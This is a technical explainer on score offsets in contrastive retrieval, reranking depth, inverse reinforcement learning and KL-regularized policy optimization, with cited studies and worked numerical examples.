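The help page and the forum post have the same score, although the help page is 80 times as likely to be the match. The manual scores highest but is only a quarter as likely to be the match as the help page. These are still the right scores for the InfoNCE task. If the three documents were the candidates, the manual would be the match with probability 100/120, or 83%, because the help page often appears as a random filler and the manual hardly ever does.

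Adding log p(d) to the score gives the log probability of the document given the query. For the help page, 2.30 − 3.22 = −0.92, which is the log of 0.40. In the energy reading, exp(score) is the factor by which the query multiplies a document's background frequency, so calculating the document's frequency for this query requires both the score and the background frequency.

By Bayes' rule, R also equals p(q | d)/p(q), so the best contrastive score ranks documents by how probable the query is given the document. Some rerankers compute this probability directly with a language model. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) notes that it can be used in place of the probability of the document given the query if all documents have the same prior probability, which they do not in the example. Whether to correct for this depends on why the help page is so common in the training data.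 Its frequency is useful information if users often want the page, but if the people who assembled the data happened to oversample it, dividing by p(d) removes that distortion.

### Negatives and offsets

When the wrong candidates, called negatives, come from a distribution n(d) other than p(d), the same derivation puts n(d) in the denominator instead. A common shortcut is to use the matches of other queries in the same training batch as negatives, which makes n(d) roughly equal to p(d). Drawing negatives uniformly from the whole collection would make the denominator constant, and the help page would then score 1.39 above the manual. Developers also add hard negatives, which are documents that resemble a match but are wrong. These depend on the query, so the score comes to measure how a match differs from a hard negative. It may be unreliable for documents that resemble neither, because training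 rarely or never includes them.

The offset c(q) is arbitrary in the same way as the offset in reward models, so a rule such as "show only results above 5" has no consistent meaning across queries.

In some applications the offset can change a decision. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn to reach goals by contrastive training. The robot's situation and action together serve as the query, and the goal serves as the document. To choose an action, the robot compares scores that may each have a different offset, so the training needs an extra term to restrain the offsets.

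### The "none of these" class

Ryu and colleagues remove the offset by adding one more hypothesis, that all K documents came from the background and none is a match. They give this class a fixed weight, which is 1 in their experiments. Its probability is then

1 / (1 + Σ exp(s(q, d(j)))).

For the three router documents, the probability of "none of these" is 1/121, or 0.83%. Adding 2.30 to every score multiplies each exponential by ten. This leaves the relative chances of the three documents unchanged but lowers the probability of "none of these" to 0.08%, which is wrong, so the loss goes up. Only c(q) = 0 gives the right probabilities for all K + 1 classes. With a single candidate, the task is to decide whether a query and a document belong together, and the score is the log-odds that they do when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

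The anchor also matters for a second use of InfoNCE, the estimation of mutual information, which is the average of the pointwise values over matching pairs. Researchers have often taken the value of the loss, with its sign reversed and a constant added, as an estimate. Ryu and colleagues show that it falls short for every finite K. If D is the KL divergence of p(d | q) from p(d) in bits, the estimate cannot exceed

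D − log2(1 + (2^D − 1)/K).

For a true divergence D of 2 bits, the ceiling is 1.19 bits with K = 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with K = 64. An older bound, the smaller of D and log2 K, would have allowed the full 2 bits with 4 candidates. The ceiling is lower because a random document sometimes looks as good as the match, so even a perfect classifier can't always identify the match with certainty. This limits the value of the loss but does not distort the best score, which is the same for every K apart from the offset. With the anchor, averaging the scores of matching pairs gave the most accurate estimates on benchmarks with known mutual information.

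A fixed scale helps when people compare scores across contexts. Ryu and colleagues predicted which proteins interact by checking whether a pair's score exceeded a threshold. The anchored method ranked a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one 80% of the time for one family of proteins and 97% for another, more often than any of the four alternatives they tried. They left out ordinary InfoNCE because its arbitrary offsets rule out a common threshold.

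The anchor made no such difference to learned representations. An image network was trained without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and a simple linear classifier was then fitted to its features. Accuracy was 65.98% with ordinary InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchor. The paper infers that the offset was either nearly constant or irrelevant to the quality of the features. The classifier used only the features, not the scores, so a wrong offset could have lowered accuracy only by making the features worse. The result therefore does not carry over to systems that apply a cut-off to scores.

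### Ranking by probability and ranking by utility

Under Stephen Robertson's 1977 probability ranking principle, a search system should rank documents from most to least likely to be relevant. Relevance here is a separate yes-or-no question for each document, whereas the probabilities p(d | q) must sum to 1 across documents. If a hundred documents answer a query equally well, each is certainly relevant but has only a 1% chance of being "the" match. Even an anchored contrastive score would then be 4.61 lower for each of them than for an equally common document that is the only answer to its query.

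Ranking documents by probability of relevance also maximizes expected utility under two conditions. Suppose the user gains utility v from reading a relevant document and loses c from reading an irrelevant one. Showing a document with probability p of relevance then has an expected utility of pv − (1 − p)c, which rises with p. The best list is therefore in decreasing order of p and ends where p drops below c/(v + c). This argument holds only if v and c are the same for every document and the value of a document doesn't depend on which others the user has read.

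Redundant documents violate the second requirement. Suppose 60% of people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 40% want the metal. The collection has two near-identical pages about the planet, each relevant with probability 0.6, and one page about the metal. If there is room for two results, Robertson's principle selects both planet pages. This maximizes the expected number of relevant results, at 1.2, but gives 40% of users nothing relevant. Showing one page on each subject would give every user a relevant result, although the expected number would fall to 1.0.

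In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in systems that search the web to write reports. In their example, every document retrieved for the query "how to treat depression" is relevant, but two repeat each other, one of those is from an unreliable source, and none covers self-regulation. They trained a reranker to select a whole set of documents, with rewards for coverage, consistency and lack of repetition, as well as for the authority and timeliness of each source. Reports based on its selections averaged 60.1 on four benchmarks, 2.6 points higher than with the next-best reranker. The training changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to reduced repetition alone.

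A score that is a proper probability can also mislead when the hypothesis changes. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) presents a reranker for queries with conditions attached, such as "official sources only". A small model estimates the probability that a document is useful and the probability that it meets each condition, and the score is the product of these estimates. On a measure of whether documents moved up or down as the conditions required, the reranker averaged 50.9, against 33.5 for GPT-4o. On a stricter measure that compares a document's raw scores with and without the conditions, it got 19.2, against 32.1 for GPT-4o. Each extra condition multiplies the score by a number below 1, so even a document that meets the condition tends to lose points. When the stricter measure was computed from ranks instead, the reranker's result rose to 67.0.

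### Language models as retrievers

Jin and colleagues apply these ideas to the training of language models. In their analogy, the prompt is the query and the set of all possible responses is the collection. The language model is the retriever, because it generates likely responses, and the reward model is the reranker, because it processes the prompt and a response together and outputs one score. Best-of-N selection is then retrieval followed by reranking. A good reranker could raise accuracy considerably. Mistral 7B solved 46.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with its single most likely answer, but for 94.8% of them at least one of 100 sampled answers was correct.

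The mathematics is close too. For a policy that is optimal under the KL-regularized objective,

reward = beta × log(policy / reference policy) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

This has the same form as the best contrastive score, with the optimized policy in place of p(d | q) and the reference policy in place of p(d). The prompt-only term cancels as before, so Jin and colleagues could replace DPO's pairwise loss with ranking losses from retrieval. In their method, LARPO, the language model writes ten responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the ranking before the next round.

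They report average relative gains of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and 13.7% on the hard part of MixEval. The gains varied a good deal. With the base version of Mistral 7B, LARPO's best length-corrected win rate was 34.9%, against 21.5% for the best existing method, while with the instruction-tuned version it was 32.9% against 32.1%. Part of LARPO's advantage may come from additional data, since their version of iterative DPO had only two responses per prompt. Additional data may also explain part of the difference between losses on a small Gemma model, where the Plackett-Luce loss reached 49.8% and the pairwise loss 41.4%, because the pairwise loss used two responses per prompt and the other losses used four.

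In another experiment, on mathematics problems, training worked better when the negative (the rejected response) was a wrong answer to the same problem than when it was an answer to something else. It worked best when the wrong answer was one the model was likely to give.

The analogy has limits, some of which Jin and colleagues point out. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of under 100,000, so training can compute the softmax over all of them, while a retriever with a million or more documents has to use a sample. As a result, a language model's scores give log p(token | context) plus an offset, without the division by background frequency. Jin and colleagues also note that a reranker refines the retriever's similarity estimates, whereas a reward model can add criteria, such as style or safety, that were absent from the language model's earlier training.

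Looking further down a search ranking also differs from sampling more responses in best-of-N selection, because the retriever has already ranked each later document below the earlier ones, whereas best-of-N responses all come from the same distribution.

### Reranking more candidates

If a reranker ordered documents by their probability of relevance given all the available evidence, giving it more candidates could not reduce the expected number of relevant documents in the top ten. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real rerankers behave this way. It combined three retrievers with four rerankers on five academic datasets and three from business settings, raised the number of reranked documents to 5,000 or more, and measured recall, the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten.

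| Outcome, as a share of all combinations | Academic (60 combinations) | Business (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking beat the retriever alone at some depth | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It did so, and the greatest depth was the best | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It did so, but was worse than the retriever alone at the greatest depth | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Some of the rerankers' errors were bizarre. For a query about blood lactate in Gabonese children, one reranker ranked a text about a dishwashing apparatus fourth and the relevant paper 34th. The retriever had ranked the paper sixth and the dishwashing text below 4,600th. Jacob and colleagues call documents like the dishwashing text phantom hits. They checked the rerankers' choices by hand and concluded that unlabelled relevant documents did not explain the losses.

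Jacob and colleagues' main conjecture is that rerankers see too few negatives in training. In one pair of models, the retriever was trained with 16,384 random negatives at a time and the reranker with four. Rerankers may also train mostly on negatives that a retriever picked as plausible matches. If so, their scores separate matches from near misses, but nothing in training forces them to give a low score to an unrelated text, such as one about dishwashing. Even if such errors are rare, they can spoil the results when the reranker scores many candidates. If one irrelevant document in a thousand gets a very high score by mistake, 100 candidates contain 0.1 of them on average, and 5,000 contain five, enough to fill half of the top ten. Jacob and colleagues compare this to best-of-N selection with a reward model, where a large N can also turn up responses whose high scores are mistakes.

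Sorting by the reranker's score alone also ignores the retriever's ranking. A rank below 4,600th is evidence against a document, and a shallow search uses that evidence by leaving the document out. This fits their suggestion that reranking works as an ensemble of two imperfect models that correct each other's errors.

One reranker in their tests, the general language model GPT-4o mini, improved steadily as it ranked more candidates. It ordered documents in overlapping groups of 20, and they ran it with one retriever and up to 1,000 candidates. They suggest that comparing documents side by side helps, but the model also differed from the other rerankers in its training. *Robustness of IR Models to Collection Growth* (Lionis, MacAvaney and Ganguly, 2026) found that every model tested lost some quality when irrelevant documents were added to the collection. In that study, rerankers that take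 other documents into account were no more effective than those that score each document alone.

Other tests also suggest that whether more candidates help depends on the strength of the reranker. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker brought little benefit with 10 candidates and did worse with 100. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports that increasing the candidates from 10 to 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode raised nDCG@10 from about 33 to 40. This metric measures how near the top the relevant documents are. But *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* reports that reasoning made rerankers that score one document at a time label too many documents relevant, which hurt most when nearly all the candidates were irrelevant.

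At moderate depths, adding candidates can make little difference. *RidgeRank* (2026), which reranks visual documents by combining scores, improved up to about 20 candidates with two underlying models, then stayed within about a point up to 100. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) compared 50 candidates with 100 and found differences too small to distinguish from zero, though using 100 took about twice the computation.

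The best depth also varies from query to query. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, had a language model label documents for 1,000 queries, then reranked the results of a keyword search to every depth up to 1,000. The rankings for some queries kept improving with depth, while others ended up worse than the retriever's original order. Choosing the best depth for each query in hindsight improved results by more than 7% with a fifth of the reranking, though choosing in hindsight also benefits from chance. A practical rule has to predict the depth beforehand, which most of the eleven standard predictors of query difficulty did poorly. A language model's rating of the retriever's first ten results did better and cut the average depth to 331 without lowering average quality.

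## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover from behaviour?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner only watches an expert act and infers a reward that would explain the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner usually knows which states the expert can be in, which actions are available and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another (the dynamics). It also knows or assumes a discount factor, a number below 1 by which the expert multiplies a reward for every step of delay.

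Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward from behaviour. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can use any reward that produces good copies. Finding out what the expert values requires the right reward, which is much harder to get because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, including whatever the expert did.

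### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these counts. They then looked for a distribution over routes with the same average counts as the drivers' routes. Many distributions meet this condition, so they took the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. It has the form

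P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z,

where a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, here a route. This is an energy-based model with the reward as negative energy. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route 2.72 times as likely.

Training raises the weight of a feature when the drivers' routes contain more of it than the model's routes, and lowers it when they contain less. Once the average amount of each feature matches, the model's routes earn the same expected reward as the drivers' routes under any weights. This guarantees the quality of the imitation, but does not show that the learned weights are the drivers' own.

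The normalizer Z is a sum over all possible routes. The Pittsburgh map had about three onward choices per road segment, which gives about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 choices. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards from the destination. Each state's contribution to Z is a sum over its actions of exp(reward) times the next state's contribution, so the computation grows with the size of the map and the length of the route, not with the number of routes. This works only if the states are few enough to list and the dynamics are known, which rules out a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics.

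The model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance on 7,403 test trips, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The learned weights therefore captured something about the drivers' choices beyond travel time.

### Telling the expert from the policy

For larger problems, a learner can estimate Z from samples. It trains a policy to produce high-reward trajectories, then averages exp(reward)/q over them, where q is the policy's probability of producing each one. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that a version of this method is equivalent to training a classifier.

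A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. In IRL, the generator is the policy and the real samples are the expert's trajectories. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, and the expert produces a trajectory with probability p and the policy with probability q, the best possible output is p/(p + q). Its log-odds are

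log p − log q.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole quantity. But the policy's own probability q is usually easy to compute, so Finn and colleagues build it into the discriminator and leave only the rest to be learned:

log-odds = reward − log Z − log q.

The reward is the output of a neural network, and log Z is a single trainable number. The discriminator is optimal when reward − log Z = log p, which is the maximum-entropy model again. This condition does not depend on the policy, so the best reward stays the same while the policy changes.

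The equivalence also holds during training, before either model is optimal. Finn and colleagues show that the value of Z that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the sampling estimate of the normalizer. With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward network equals the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL. A policy trained on the discriminator's log-odds maximizes expected reward plus its own entropy. This is the KL-regularized objective with beta equal to 1 and a uniform reference over trajectories.

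Without the correction for q, the log-odds mean something different. Suppose an expert takes route X 80% of the time and route Y 20%.

| How often the policy takes X | Raw log-odds of X | Raw log-odds of Y | X after adding log q | Y after adding log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 95% | −0.17 | 1.39 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The raw score measures how much more often the expert takes a route than the current policy does. When the policy matches the expert, both routes score zero, so the score doesn't show which one the expert prefers. When the policy takes X too often, Y scores higher, even though the expert takes X four times as often as Y. The score is useful for correcting the current policy, but a developer who saved it and trained a new policy to maximize it could get the opposite of the expert's preference.

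The best contrastive retrieval score is the same kind of ratio, and adding back the logarithm of the background frequency turns it into a log-probability too. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning uses an ordinary discriminator. Finn and colleagues note that this leaves the reward implicit and impossible to recover, so users keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

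### The log-policy as a reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts with a simpler classifier, which predicts the expert's next action from the current state. Training such a classifier is called behaviour cloning. The paper assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + discount × expected V(next state),

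V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions.

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This is the random-utility model from the discussion of reward models, with Gumbel noise, applied to an expert who looks ahead.

One reward that fits the behaviour is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. To check this, suppose that V is zero in every future state. Then Q equals r, so exp(Q) equals π. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so V is log 1, or zero, as supposed, and the predicted choices match the observed ones. A perfect behaviour-cloning classifier therefore supplies a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but under this reward the expert has no reason to plan and takes every action for its own sake.

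All other solutions have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − discount × expected c(next state),

where c can be any bounded function of the state. This change to a reward is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at one step cancels the amount added at the next, so only c of the starting state remains. Every course of action from that state gains the same total, and the expert's choices don't change. Potential shaping is the offset ambiguity of the earlier sections extended to sequences of actions.

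### An anchor action

To choose one solution, the analyst fixes the reward of one action in every state, often by giving a "do nothing" action a reward of zero. The economist John Rust used such a normalization in a 1987 model of when a bus depot replaces its engines. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, a depot manager either keeps or replaces an engine each month. A kept engine is worn by the next month, and a replaced one is good. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for replacing an engine is fixed at zero.

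| Engine | Action | Probability | Log-policy reward | Anchored reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 90% | −0.11 | 3.65 |
| Good | Replace | 10% | −2.30 | 0 |
| Worn | Keep | 50% | −0.69 | 1.45 |
| Worn | Replace | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |

The manager keeps worn engines half the time, so the log-policy reward is the same for both actions. Under the anchored reward, however, keeping a worn engine is better this month by 1.45, perhaps because it saves the price of a new one, and replacing it is better for the future by the same amount. If the choice had no effect on the future, the anchored reward would be the log-odds of keeping against replacing.

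The two rewards agree on the difference in value between policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the depot starts with a worn engine. Under either reward, replacing it once and then never again has a value 0.53 higher than never replacing it. Each policy's total differs by 21.4 between the two rewards, but this amount is the same for both policies and cancels. The paper proves that any reward that solves the problem without a normalization gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Someone who wants only to compare policies in the expert's own environment can use the log-policy and skip the anchor.

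The two rewards can disagree when the discount factor or the dynamics change. With a discount factor of 0.5, the single replacement is better by 0.29 under the log-policy reward, but never replacing is better by 0.35 under the anchored reward. If the dynamics change because a bad batch of engines wears out within a month, replacing a worn engine no longer improves future rewards. Keeping and replacing are still equally good under the log-policy reward, but keeping is better by 1.45 under the anchored reward.

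The anchored reward gives the right answer to these new questions only if the anchor is true. In the depot, the anchor assumes that replacing an engine costs the same whether the old one is good or worn. The choice of zero doesn't matter, because a different constant would shift all four rewards equally. But if the depot can sell a good used engine for more than a worn one, the anchor is wrong, and no one could detect the error from the manager's choices.

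The paper's method, GenPQR, first estimates the policy by classification and then finds the right c by regression. In simulations where the anchor was true, the log of the estimated policy had a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, while GenPQR's normalized reward, computed from the same estimate, had a correlation of 0.72. Measured outcomes can also replace an assumed anchor. In a simulation with 20 actions, a second dataset recorded outcomes without the actions that led to them. Using that dataset's average outcome in each state as the normalization cut the squared error from 0.44 to 0.21.

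The method handles rare actions poorly because it depends on logarithms of probabilities. If the expert takes an action 0.1% of the time and the classifier estimates 1%, the log-policy is off by 2.3, the same error as estimating 100% for an action taken 10% of the time. For an action the expert never takes, the logarithm is minus infinity. In the experiments, the researchers replaced estimated probabilities below 1% with 1%.

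### A probability for each reward function

An anchor selects one reward from those that fit the behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. The paper illustrates the need for this with an expert who keeps moving among three states, since a high reward in any one of them would explain the movement.

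Their method amounts to classification in which the classes are reward functions. Before seeing any behaviour, the analyst gives each reward function R a prior probability. The chance of seeing the expert take action a in state s, if R is the right one, is proportional to

exp(α × Q*(s, a; R)).

Here Q* is the total discounted reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α is how confident the analyst is that the expert can choose well. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function after the observations.

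Suppose two reward functions are equally probable at first, and the expert would take a certain action 80% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. Each time the expert takes it, the log-odds of the first reward function rise by log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. After five times, the log-odds are 2.35, so the first reward function has a probability of 91%. The increases can be added because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the observations are independent given the reward function.

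(This calculation divides by the total of exp(α × Q*) over the actions, which differs from one reward function to another. Ramachandran and Amir's final formula treats that total as a constant. Taken literally, it would make a reward function more probable merely because someone had added the same amount to all its rewards, although this has no effect on the expert's choices.)

For the two rewards in the depot, the likelihood ratio is always 1, because potential shaping never changes the predicted choices. If they start out equally probable, they stay equally probable however much data is collected. Any preference between them must therefore come from the prior, which replaces the anchor but is less visible. The posterior still shows that the question is open, whereas a single fitted reward gives no sign that another would have fitted equally well.

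For some decisions, the analyst needs only the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the expert's goal is the first state with posterior probability 40%, the second with 35% and the third with 25%, and each step spent there is worth 1. One policy spends half its time in the first state and the rest in a worthless one. Another alternates between the second and third states. The first policy earns more per step under the most probable reward function (0.5 against 0), but the second earns more under the average reward (0.30 against 0.20).

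Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its value under the mean reward equals the mean of its values under each reward function. Win probabilities are not linear in scores, so averaging the scores first generally gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. The mean reward makes sense only if all the reward functions use the same units, which in this model depends on a fixed α.

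In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior average was closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and policies based on it lost less value. The experts in these tests were imperfect because one had not finished learning and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir also show that when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior.

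### The noise level

All these methods assume that the expert's probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value, so the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The behaviour then determines only the product of the reward and α, so doubling every reward and halving α leaves the choices unchanged. For example, a novice and a veteran may value a faster route equally, but the novice takes it 80% of the time and the veteran 95%. An analyst who assumes α = 1 for both will infer advantages of 1.39 and 2.94, and will mistake the veteran's greater consistency for a preference about twice as strong.

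Skalse and Abate prove that if the only mistake is a wrong value of α, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. But the reward's units matter when someone adds it to a cost in dollars or combines the rewards of several people, just as they mattered when Bradley-Terry scores came from judgements with different amounts of noise.

The sign of α is also an assumption, because an expert who tries to maximize a reward behaves identically to one who tries to minimize its negative. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied learners that must infer both the reward and the expert's way of choosing from the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a preference for simple explanations always leaves degenerate solutions in this setting. Something other than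 the behaviour has to establish that the expert is trying to do well.

### Duplicate options

When exp(reward) determines frequency, the result depends on how the analyst counts options. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. One path branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then divide. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's rule assigns probabilities one choice at a time, based only on the best continuation of each option, so it gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each.

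Suppose an analyst observes drivers taking the separate path 50% of the time and the other two paths 25% each. The choice-by-choice rule implies that all three are equally good, while the maximum-entropy model implies that the separate path is better by log 2, or 0.69. If the other two paths are really different routes, either answer could be right. If they differ only in which side of a small traffic island the driver passes, the 0.69 comes entirely from counting one route twice. The effect grows with the number of such forks. A back road with ten of them has 1,024 versions. If drivers use it as often as the interstate and spread evenly over the versions, each version's inferred reward is 6.93 lower than the interstate's. Luce's rule has the same problem with paraphrases, but the number of near-duplicates can grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory.

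The choice-by-choice rule has its own fault, since a route's probability depends on where it branches. As Ziebart and colleagues note, the best policy may not be the most probable one, and the probabilities can change for the return trip from B to A. On the taxi data, the maximum-entropy model predicted routes slightly better than the choice-by-choice rule, matching 78.8% of the distance against 77.3%. It also gave the observed routes higher probabilities, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91. Part of the gap in log-probability may come from training, where the maximum-entropy model considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

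### When the expert chooses differently

People depart from noisy optimality in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that their preferences between rewards at two dates change as the dates approach, and that many are sensitive to risk. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test what happens when a learner ignores such departures. In one example, a person on a grid sees only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward at the bottom, unaware of a larger one at the top. A learner that assumes noisy optimality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across the tests, a learner that knew the kind of irrationality did better with some kinds than others, but these differences were much smaller than the harm from assuming the wrong kind.

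A good fit to the behaviour does not rule out this mistake. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward for which the model predicts exactly that policy. The log-policy is one such reward. The model would therefore fit the short-sighted person's choices perfectly with a reward that is not that person's own.

Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses are harmless. If the expert chooses noisily in the way the analyst assumes, unlimited data determine the correct ranking of all policies in that environment. An analyst who needs only the optimal policy can relax that assumption considerably. Under the choice-by-choice rule, the expert only has to take the best action most often and every other action sometimes. But if the analyst assumes a perfectly optimal expert, no departure from that assumption is safe.

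Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within a distance below 0.5 of the true one.

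This happens because the potential shaping terms cancel only at the right discount factor. If the factor is wrong by 0.01 and c differs by 1,000 between two states, a difference of 10 is left over, which can be much larger than the real reward. The theorem covers every possible reward, including ones with hidden potentials this large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of these failures, if the set still contains the true reward. An anchor is one such restriction, and it works well in the depot example. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 when the true one is 0.9 gets rewards of 3.48 and 1.29 for keeping good and worn engines, close to the correct 3.65 and 1.45.

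A related theorem shows that tiny errors in the observed policy can also produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an expert takes one of two actions 50.1% of the time, but the estimate from the data is 49.9%. The inferred preference is then reversed, so a measure that ignores the size of rewards places the true and inferred rewards as far apart as possible. But the expert was almost indifferent, so the mistake would do very little harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer paper that the proof there relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

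## What does a KL-regularized policy optimize under each reading?

Developers who train a language model already have reward scores and want the policy that does best on them, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. A short formula gives the single best policy under the KL-regularized objective. The formula is the same whether the scores are log-odds, energies or utilities, but the resulting behaviour can be very different.

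### Deriving the best policy

For a fixed prompt, let q(y) be the probability that a policy gives response y, ref(y) the reference policy's probability and r(y) the score. The objective is

Σ q(y) r(y) − beta × Σ q(y) log(q(y)/ref(y)).

Moving the score inside the logarithm turns this into

−beta × Σ q(y) log(q(y) / [ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta)]).

The values in square brackets do not sum to 1, so they are not yet a distribution. If Z is their sum, dividing by Z gives the exponential tilt,

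tilt(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z,

and the objective becomes

beta × log Z − beta × KL(q ‖ tilt).

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the tilt, so the tilt is the best policy. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the equation also ranks every other policy. If a network cannot represent the tilt exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ tilt).

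In the running example, with log-odds as scores and beta equal to 1, the values in brackets are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 99 and 0.01 × 999. They sum to 19.8, so the tilt gives A 4.5% of the time, B 45.0% and C 50.5%. The maximum of the objective is log 19.8, or 2.99. The earlier policy, which gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, scored 2.00. The shortfall of 0.99 equals its KL divergence from the tilt.

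### A posterior, an energy and a price

If we read the formula as Bayes' rule, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/beta) is the likelihood of some evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe KL-regularized training as variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

Under the energy reading, which doesn't involve evidence, each response has the energy −log ref(y) − r(y)/beta. This is low if the reference policy often produces the response or if the score is high. The scores multiply the odds of C over B by 10.1, but the reference policy produces B 9 times as often as C, so C occurs 1.12 times as often as B. Beta corresponds to temperature in physics. Lowering it magnifies the effect of score differences and leaves the reference policy's contribution unchanged.

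In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) treat a decision as a change from habitual behaviour that uses resources. They assume that the resources needed to bring about an event depend only on its probability p, add up over successive steps and are greater for less probable events. The only function that fits is a constant times −log p. In their physical example, pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of a box's volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

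The reference policy gives C 1% of the time, so a policy that always gives C has a KL penalty of 4.61 when beta is 1. Its net value is 6.91 − 4.61 = 2.30. Always giving B has a net value of 2.19. The tilted policy does better than either, with an expected score of 5.55 and a penalty of 2.57. Ortega and Braun call the best net value, beta × log Z, the certainty equivalent, because it is the guaranteed amount worth as much as the chance to choose. (They write beta for the inverse of the quantity used here.) The certainty equivalent falls towards the reference policy's average score, 0.48, as beta grows, and rises towards the best response's score, 6.91, as beta shrinks.

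This account needs the utility reading because it subtracts a penalty from an average score. Beta sets how much value offsets a given departure from habit. Ortega and Braun have in mind the use of resources such as time and computation, and give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. But a trained language model can write C as easily as A, so in RLHF beta is a penalty weight that developers choose, not a measure of the resources the model uses.

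### When is the tilt a literal posterior?

Call a response good if it beats the reference answer. Suppose the reference policy writes a response and a judge reports that it was good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the response was y is now

ref(y) × p(good | y) / p(good).

This equals the tilt for every response only if

r(y)/beta = log p(good | y) + an amount that depends only on the prompt.

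Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for written feedback in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. The distribution of responses conditioned on a positive comment is the best KL-regularized policy when beta is 1 and the reward is the log-probability of that comment given the response.

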